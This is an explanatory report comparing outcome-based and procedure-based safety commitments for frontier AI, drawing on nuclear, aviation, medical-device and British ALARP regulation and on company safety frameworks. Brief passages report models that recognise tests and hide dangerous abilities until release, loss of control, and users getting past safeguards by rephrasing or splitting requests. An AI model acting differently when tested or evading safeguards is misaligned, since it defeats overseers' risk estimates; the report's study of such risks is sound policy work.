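# Reducing AI risk to a set threshold or following set steps: two kinds of safety commitment for frontier AI

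## What is the difference between promising a level of risk and promising a set of steps?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can write software, answer specialist scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers have made two basic kinds of public promise about preventing severe harm. A developer can promise an outcome, meaning that it will keep adding protections, and will not go ahead with a model, until the remaining risk is below a level it set in advance. Or it can promise a procedure, meaning that it will carry out a list of steps and then go ahead. Most real commitments mix the two, so a reader has to check each clause to see which kind it contains.

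### The risks and the means of reducing them

Company safety policies concentrate on a few extreme harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of these policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattack and highly autonomous behaviour. The worry about weapons is that a model could help a novice as much as an expert adviser would. Models can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several companies added protections to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. In cybersecurity, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use AI tools in their operations.

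Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. Developers have since grown more wary about containing their own models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) alone.

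The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A mitigation is any measure that lowers either one. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what models answer, limit who gets access, watch for signs of misuse, and guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the developer's controls. Delaying a release is also a mitigation, but not a safeguard, which is a measure built into or around the model. No mitigation works perfectly. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller parts, so developers layer several measures in the hope that one catches what another misses.

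*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a model is safe, gives a small example of accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. A model has knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons because its training data include such material, and the data are too vast for the developer to remove it all. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The person responsible may then accept a remaining risk, in this case a greater tendency to flatter the user as a side effect of training. The example includes a source of danger, a response and a decision to accept what is left, but no figure for how much risk is left or how much would be too much. Completing and recording this analysis would fulfil a promise to do only that, but it would not show whether the developer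 had kept a promise to meet a set level of risk.

### Two kinds of commitment

A procedure-based commitment is a promise to carry out stated steps. The developer keeps it by finishing those steps, whatever risk remains. An outcome-based commitment is a promise to reach a stated result, here a residual risk below a set threshold. The developer chooses the steps and has to find new ones if the obvious ones don't reduce the risk enough.

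In practice an outcome-based commitment ties the developer to a loop:

1. Identify a harm, in terms specific enough to estimate.
2. Estimate its risk with the model as it stands.
3. Compare the estimate with the threshold.
4. If the risk is too high, add mitigations or strengthen the existing ones.
5. Estimate the risk again with those mitigations in place.
6. Proceed if the residual risk is below the threshold, with a safety margin for error in the estimate. If it is not, go back to step 4, or stop if no adequate mitigation is available.

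In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how a company could run such a loop. They start from a risk tolerance, their term for the level of risk a developer must not exceed, which they prefer to express as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they instead set a maximum probability for a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

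Developers cannot measure a probability like that directly, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two measurable quantities: how capable the model is at dangerous tasks, and how well the mitigations work. Let *R*(*c*, *m*) be the yearly risk from a model with capability *c* under mitigations of strength *m*, and let *T* be the threshold. The developer needs *R*(*c*, *m*) ≤ *T*. Because risk rises with capability and falls with mitigation, the developer can fix *T*, measure *c*, and then work out the smallest acceptable *m*. In their example, which they label fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The developer would then have to maintain the third level on a scale of security against theft to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. They concede that drawing such a link with real numbers remains difficult.

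This approach differs from a checklist in the order of decisions. Campos and colleagues want the developer to decide how much mitigation it needs before choosing measures, and to pause development if it cannot reach that target. A developer with a checklist picks the measures first and accepts whatever risk remains. Campos and colleagues also ask for repeated measurement during training and after release. An estimate from launch day can go out of date as engineers and users find ways to get more out of a finished model, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

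### One imaginary model under both commitments

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. All the numbers here are invented. The developer expects five people a year to make a serious attempt with the model, and thinks each would have a 1% chance of causing mass casualties if the model helped them fully and no chance without the model. With no mitigations, the yearly risk is about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, or 5%. The developer thinks no one should accept a yearly risk above 0.5%.

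Under the procedure-based commitment, the developer has promised to test the model's knowledge of biology, train it to refuse dangerous requests, install a filter on questions and answers, and pay an outside team to spend two weeks trying to get past these protections. It does all four. The outside team gets through in one attempt out of five. The developer records this result and releases the model, because it promised only to commission the test, not to pass it. The residual risk is 5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1%, which is down from 5% but still twice the acceptable 0.5%.

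Under an outcome-based commitment with a threshold of 0.5%, the developer cannot yet release the model after the same result. It adds identity checks and closer monitoring, which together let only one attempt in twenty through. The new estimate is 5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. The developer may now release the model if it thinks the gap between 0.25% and 0.5% is wide enough to cover errors in its estimate. If the new measures had not lowered the risk enough and it had nothing else to try, it would have had to withhold the model.

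A developer can also keep risk below the threshold without taking the steps it promised. Suppose it never installs the promised filter, but gives the model only to a few dozen laboratories that it has vetted, and so expects one serious attempt every ten years. Even if refusal training stops only half of such attempts, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, which is a tenth of the threshold.

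| What the developer did | Estimated yearly risk | Procedure-based commitment | Outcome-based commitment (below 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 1% | Kept | Not met: add mitigations or hold back |
| All four steps, plus identity checks and monitoring | 0.25% | Kept | Met, if the margin is wide enough |
| No filter, but access for vetted laboratories only | 0.05% | Broken | Met |

It matters a lot which step the developer skips. Without the filter, the developer still has its evidence about the risk and can compensate with other measures. If it had skipped the outside team's test, the risk might have been just as low, but the developer would have had much less reason to think so. An outcome-based commitment is about the risk itself, but the developer has to use an estimate of that risk to decide whether to release, and good estimates come from procedures. This is one reason the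 two kinds of commitment so often appear together.

The example also shows why plain steps are attractive. An outsider with access can check whether a filter exists, but checking the 0.25% figure is much harder because it depends on a guess about how many people will try. If fifty people a year tried instead of five, the risk would be about 2.5%, and the developer would have released the model in good faith at a risk five times its own threshold.

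### If-then commitments

Much of what companies have promised falls between the two. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Karnofsky (2024) described the if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote as an advocate, though he lists its weaknesses at length.

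In his main example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic CBRN weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10%. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only in ways that mean a determined actor "would reliably fail" to get such advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor even store the model until it can.

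The 10% in this example describes what the model can do and is not a risk threshold. It is the chance that one person succeeds, given that the person tries with the model's help. The yearly risk of an attack also depends on how many people try, what protections they meet, and what the rest of society does. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis and other key materials could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The model would then pose much less risk, though its capability would be unchanged. Pistillo (2025) writes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that company policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk.

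The developer's obligation after the trigger can be a set of steps or a result. A company could write, "If the model crosses the tripwire, we will add refusal training, a filter and monitoring." It would keep that promise by putting those measures in place, even if attackers could easily bypass them. Karnofsky's condition instead requires a result. To check it, he proposes a red team, a group that tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model and approves the protections only if it cannot. This is close to an outcome-based commitment, but "reliably fail" has no numerical threshold, so careful readers could disagree about whether one success in a thousand attempts would breach it.

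Companies' wording is similarly loose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable system. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account of its practice, describes a step, which is a safety review before a model may move to the next stage. It also describes an evaluation of whether the combined protections are sufficient, which concerns a result but sets no level for it. If-then commitments can become properly outcome-based if someone derives the required strength of the mitigations from a tolerated level of risk, as Campos and colleagues describe. Otherwise, a developer can carry out every mitigation it committed to and still not know how much risk it is taking.

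### The Seoul commitments

The clearest outcome-based language that companies have jointly adopted is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Other organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

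The companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds. They also undertook to set out processes for identifying additional mitigations as needed, and for developing and deploying models further only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

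The condition also applies before release. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) points out that training can produce surprises even when a company has carefully forecast a model's abilities. He suggests that companies explain before they start how they will monitor a model during training, so that they can keep to the condition on further development.

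Much of the rest of the text is procedural. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to carry out red-teaming, share information and invest in cybersecurity. Even the central passage on residual risk first requires a company to "set out explicit processes", which it can do in a document. A closing definition lets companies base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which they deploy a model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company could therefore adopt only capability thresholds, never estimate a probability of harm, and still claim to have followed the wording. The commitments are also voluntary, and the words "they assess" leave the judgement to the company.

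### The level, the measurement and the judge

People who disagree about whether a developer has reduced risk enough often confuse three separate questions: what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and who decides whether a model has passed. Two people may both accept the imaginary developer's 0.5% threshold but disagree about whether the model meets it, because one expects five attempts a year and the other expects fifty. A third may accept both the threshold and the calculation but object that the company selling the model did the calculation.

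Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative threshold for acceptable risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Campos and colleagues argue that developers without such a threshold still set a risk tolerance implicitly, through the mitigations they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Companies also have to decide which risk to count. Some look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, while others could reasonably want to limit absolute risk, which is the total.

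Risk is hard to measure, wherever the threshold is set. A red team may fail to find a way past a model's safeguards even though one exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Even a strict threshold gives little protection if developers' estimate of the risk is far too low.

Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions about whether protections suffice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. In 2026 the US government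 began asking companies for voluntary access to their most advanced models before release. As of that September, it had not published the framework it uses to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not know what standard a model had to meet.

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable.

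## What have other dangerous industries learned from regulating outcomes?

Regulators of food, chemicals, reactors and aircraft have spent decades choosing between setting an outcome and prescribing a procedure. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts these regulators' rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Under technology-based regulation, the government intervenes while the firm is acting and specifies which equipment to install or which steps to follow. Under performance-based regulation, it sets a result, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a toxic chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, but the firm chooses the controls.

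A performance rule is the legal counterpart of an outcome-based commitment. Technology and management rules are both procedure-based, though under a management rule the firm writes much of the procedure. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a management rule telling meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points where they could control them, set a limit at each point and record what they did when a reading exceeded it. Inspectors can review the plan and take samples, but the plant chooses the limits. Some management rules are weaker, such as the one in Massachusetts that makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less but does not make them carry out the plan.

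Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about, or a close proxy, and on how similar the firms are and how slowly their technology changes. A regulator can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, for example, without installing a detector. If measurement is cheap, performance rules usually cost less than technology rules because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. If most firms work in much the same way, the government can reasonably prescribe a technology. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for management rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. They warn that unless the regulator designs the rule well, firms may not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public.

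### Nuclear power: a numerical goal behind ordinary rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has numerical goals for reactor accidents but does not use them to decide whether to license a reactor. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to decide what that meant. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators had no way to calculate the risk of a reactor accident until 1975. Before then they made pessimistic assumptions about what could go wrong and required protection against those events. The NRC's advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

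In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would have to follow before a reactor's core was damaged, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and that emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 such breaks. The core damage frequency from that path is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Analysts add up all the paths to get the total core damage frequency.

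The NRC's 1986 goals concern health. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These risks depend on the site as well as the reactor, so the NRC's staff and advisers came to rely on simpler figures. They look for a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged.

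The NRC had trouble finding a good proxy for its health goals. It had also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it hadn't defined "large". Its staff worked on a definition for several years and concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The Commission then let them stop working on it.

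In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its advisers had pointed to patchy data, poorly understood physics and analyses that inevitably leave something out. They also noted that the calculations mostly reflect a plant's design and take little account of how well people run it. Plants must instead comply with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors in general. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff had used the goals without stating a level of confidence. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the core damage goal would have one core damage accident about every hundred years, so several decades without one would be weak evidence that the fleet met the goal.

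### Britain: reducing risk below the limit

A threshold gives a firm no reason to reduce risk further once the firm has met it. British safety law does give firms a reason, because it requires them to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Under the test, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

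Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that the greater the risk, the more a firm should have to spend on reducing it, but HSE has no formula for when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A firm cannot use a shortage of money as an excuse. If several options pass the test, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective one is much cheaper. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

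The imaginary AI developer from earlier has an estimated yearly risk of 0.25% and a threshold of 0.5%. Its outcome-based commitment allows it to release the model if the margin is wide enough. Suppose one more filter would halve the risk to 0.125% for $5 million a year, and the attack it guards against would do $10 billion of damage. The filter would save an expected 0.00125 × $10 billion = $12.5 million a year, so under ALARP the developer would have to install it. It might well have to do so even at $20 million a year, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not yet grossly disproportionate.

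On its own, ALARP could let a very high risk continue if reducing it was expensive enough, so the British system also sets limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, refers to a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations that divided risk into three regions. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* calls these unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A firm must normally get out of the unacceptable region whatever the cost. In the tolerable region, it must keep reducing the risk until ALARP no longer requires it to.

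Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE says that inspectors usually compare what a firm does with established good practice, and that firms rarely need to evaluate everyday risks explicitly. So a rule that sounds purely outcome-based works largely through known procedures. HSE also warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. This matters most in a young industry, where companies may all do the same thing because none has found anything better.

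### Aviation: a target too strict to test

Passenger aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, or roughly 100 million flying hours. They do not consider the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

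Engineers can often support figures like this for hardware, because parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software, which does not wear out, fails when an unusual combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain. The billion-hour requirement does not count software faults.

Aviation authorities certify software by process instead, through an industry standard called DO-178C. The developer first classifies each piece of software by the worst harm its failure could cause. The worse the harm, the more steps the developer must take, such as tracing every requirement through to the code, having independent people check the work, and showing that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. This produces a large body of evidence but no failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability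 and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that no available method gave results anyone could be confident in.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why testing cannot establish very low failure probabilities. Its example is a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system's average time to failure must then be about 10 ÷ 0.000000001, or 10 billion hours. If testers run *n* copies at once, they should expect to wait 10 billion ÷ *n* hours for the first failure.

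| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | about 114 years |

Even this is optimistic, since a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely cover more than ten copies of such a system.

Littlewood and Strigini analyze the most favorable test result, in which a program does not fail during the test. They conclude that an observer who has watched the program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another 1,000 is one half, and the probability of another billion is about one in a million. For the probability of a billion more hours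 to be one half, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure.

Correcting faults as they appear does not remove the need for long testing. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures before the others, so each later correction improves the program less. In the data from one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure reached by the 40th failure, and 70 times the average reached by the 130th. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

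A good track record is also weak evidence. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all of *n* past projects, and the assessor knows nothing more, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check a system that receives only one input a day in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Software can also be very reliable without anyone having proved it beforehand. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but people knew this only from the records of many switches in service.

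Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject an argument made by some defenders of process certification, that aviation was right not to ask for a demonstration of a one-in-a-billion failure rate because nobody can provide one. They reply that someone still has to show that the required practices make accidents rarer than other practices would, and they found little hard evidence of this after two decades. They would prefer regulators to admit how little confidence the evidence supports. A regulator could then keep the system out of service, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement and openly defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk. Officials were aware of the difficulty. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight systems, quotes the head of avionics at the British aviation authority, which had certified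 the Airbus A320, conceding that there were limits to what the authority could verify about the aircraft's software.

Relying on a standard can also directly reduce safety. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases, and that a team that only follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk. A team required to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would have to look for those chances.

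### Medical devices: repeating the cycle

Makers of medical devices use a standard, ISO 14971, that works much like an outcome-based commitment. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and keeps adding controls until the risk from every hazard meets them.

For example, a nurse might enter ten times the intended dose on a pump that delivers a drug into a vein. The manufacturer should first try to remove this danger through the pump's design, such as by limiting how fast it can run. If it can't, it should add a protection such as an alarm, and only then turn to warnings and training. It also has to check whether each control creates a new hazard, because nurses who hear too many alarms, for instance, may start to ignore them.

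If the risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may ask whether the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. A heart implant can therefore carry a risk that nobody would accept in a thermometer. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer collects reports of problems and reopens the analysis if they show an estimate was wrong.

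A company that sets its own criteria could set them too loosely. Medical regulation has two protections against this that most AI companies' promises lack. Outside reviewers examine the riskier devices before they reach the market, and once thousands of hospitals are using a device, there is soon evidence of how often it fails.

### Three failures

New Zealand moved from prescriptive building rules to a performance-based code in the early 1990s. Walls had to keep water out and last for a stated number of years, and builders could choose how to achieve this. Many fixed cladding directly to the frame, without a gap to let water drain, and some used untreated timber. Water got in and the frames rotted. The code required a measurable result, but councils and private certifiers had approved these houses years before anyone could measure whether the walls achieved it. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers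 estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of around NZ$11 billion. The government later introduced licences for builders and more detailed rules for cladding.

Volkswagen's fraud involved a result that regulators could measure immediately. The United States limits the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust, and officials tested cars by running them on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move, and to run their emission controls fully only during the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting instruments to cars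 and driving them on ordinary roads. AI developers face a related difficulty with models that can recognise tests, although a model may do so without being programmed to.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. In the official review, published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. A careful analysis should have caught the fire hazard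 that probably destroyed the aircraft, but everyone went through the procedure and the resulting document gave them false confidence that the aircraft was safe.

### When each kind of rule works

A performance rule works best when a regulator can measure the harm soon and in the conditions where it occurs. Car exhaust meets this test when inspectors measure it on the road, but a leaking wall is discovered too late to stop the builder from building many more houses the same way.

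How often the harm occurs matters just as much. If something goes wrong every week, a regulator can set a limit and count. If it should go wrong once in 10,000 years, the count will almost certainly be zero both for a safe plant and for one ten times as dangerous. The NRC therefore enforced its rules and kept the numerical goal as a check on them. AI regulators could do something similar by limiting the share of red-team attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Red teams make enough attempts to measure that share. Regulators could decide how strict the limit should be from the yearly probability of a catastrophe they would tolerate, which can't be measured by counting. The NRC's trouble with "large release" is a reason for caution, since a proxy can turn out to be far stricter or far looser than the goal behind it.

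All of these rules also depend on what the regulator knows. To prescribe a technology, it has to know what works. To judge a plan or a safety case, it needs people who can recognise an analysis that only looks thorough. Nobody recognised the problem with the Nimrod's safety case in time. HSE's inspectors can draw on decades of accepted practice. Frontier AI has little accepted practice, its methods change within months, and the developers hold most of the expertise. By Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, those conditions favour management rules, but they also make it unusually hard for an outside regulator to notice when a company's plan is only paperwork.

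## What have AI companies promised?

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling the most severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The best-known developers all require some result before they release a model, but the required result differs greatly between them. It may be a risk grade, a judgement that safeguards suffice, an argument that an internal body accepts, or a score on a test.

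OpenAI adopted its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 2.2 in May 2025, and Anthropic has since moved to a third version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been at version 3.1 since April 2026. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that same month. The xAI entries below come from the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework.

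| Framework | What triggers further protection | What the company must achieve | What stops work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A risk grade of High or Critical before mitigation | A grade of Medium or lower after mitigation, for release | A grade of Critical after mitigation stops further development | Company leadership; the board can overrule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, plus listed security practices | Critical capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership; the board can overrule |
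| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A capability threshold that the model has reached, or that Anthropic cannot rule out | A safety level made up of fixed measures and results | No way to meet the safety level or match it in the interim | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | A safety case showing that the risk is acceptable | An internal body does not approve the safety case | Internal governance body |
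| Meta, version 1.1 | A model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | A risk level of Moderate, for release | Critical risk stops development | Company leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | None: the limits apply to any model it deploys | Test scores below set limits | A score over the limit blocks deployment | xAI |

### What triggers further protection

Most of the frameworks start from a capability threshold. In 2025 OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in the weapons area if it gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out every step of producing a biological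 threat through connected equipment without human help.

OpenAI chose these levels because it thinks they mark a meaningful rise in the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It does not estimate how large the rise is. Anthropic's main weapons threshold in version 2.2 was similar. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use CBRN weapons.

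A developer then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. The panel then bases its judgement on all the evidence, not on test scores alone. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

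Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply the stronger protections unless it could show that a model was well short of a threshold. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar practice. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes it act on uncertainty, which partly compensates for the weakness of the tests.

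Meta describes an "outcomes-led approach", which starts by defining catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Version 1.1 of its earlier framework did not cover loss of control. In that version, Meta worked back from each outcome to threat scenarios, which described how someone could cause it. One outcome was a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Meta then asked whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario. A model that only repeated what existing tools could do would not meet that test.

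The "outcome" in Meta's phrase is the catastrophe Meta wants to prevent. A company could start from catastrophes and still respond with a fixed list of measures, so the phrase alone doesn't imply a commitment to a risk threshold. But Version 1.1 also contained an outcome-based commitment, because it required Meta to reduce a model's risk from High to Moderate before release. Meta said it aimed to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels", and it defined its risk levels in words, without probabilities.

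### From a risk grade to a judgement

OpenAI's 2023 framework was closer to an outcome-based commitment than its replacement. OpenAI graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every risk area, once before mitigation and once after. It could release a model only if the grade after mitigation was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was High or lower. OpenAI was free to choose the mitigations.

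OpenAI (2023) graded a model High if it would let anyone with an introductory biology course create a biological weapon. To release such a model, OpenAI had to bring it down to Medium, the grade for a model that gives meaningful help only to existing experts. This requirement sets a definite result, although it describes what the model can do for a user and not how likely an attack is. OpenAI also admitted that its levels were speculative.

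The problem was that OpenAI planned to measure the second grade by running the same tests again on the model with its mitigations in place. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, but only 3 after OpenAI trains it to refuse. The new score shows that the model refuses questions worded like those in the test, but an attacker will reword them. OpenAI did intend to look for the worst known case after mitigation as well as before. But repeating the tests could not measure protections outside the model. OpenAI suggested restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, but limiting who can use a model doesn't change its answers in a test.

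In 2025 OpenAI called this method flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. OpenAI now lists the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards against each one. It decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Evidence might include how much effort a red team needs to get past the safeguards, or how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals. OpenAI compiles this in a Safeguards Report with an assessment of the remaining risk, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

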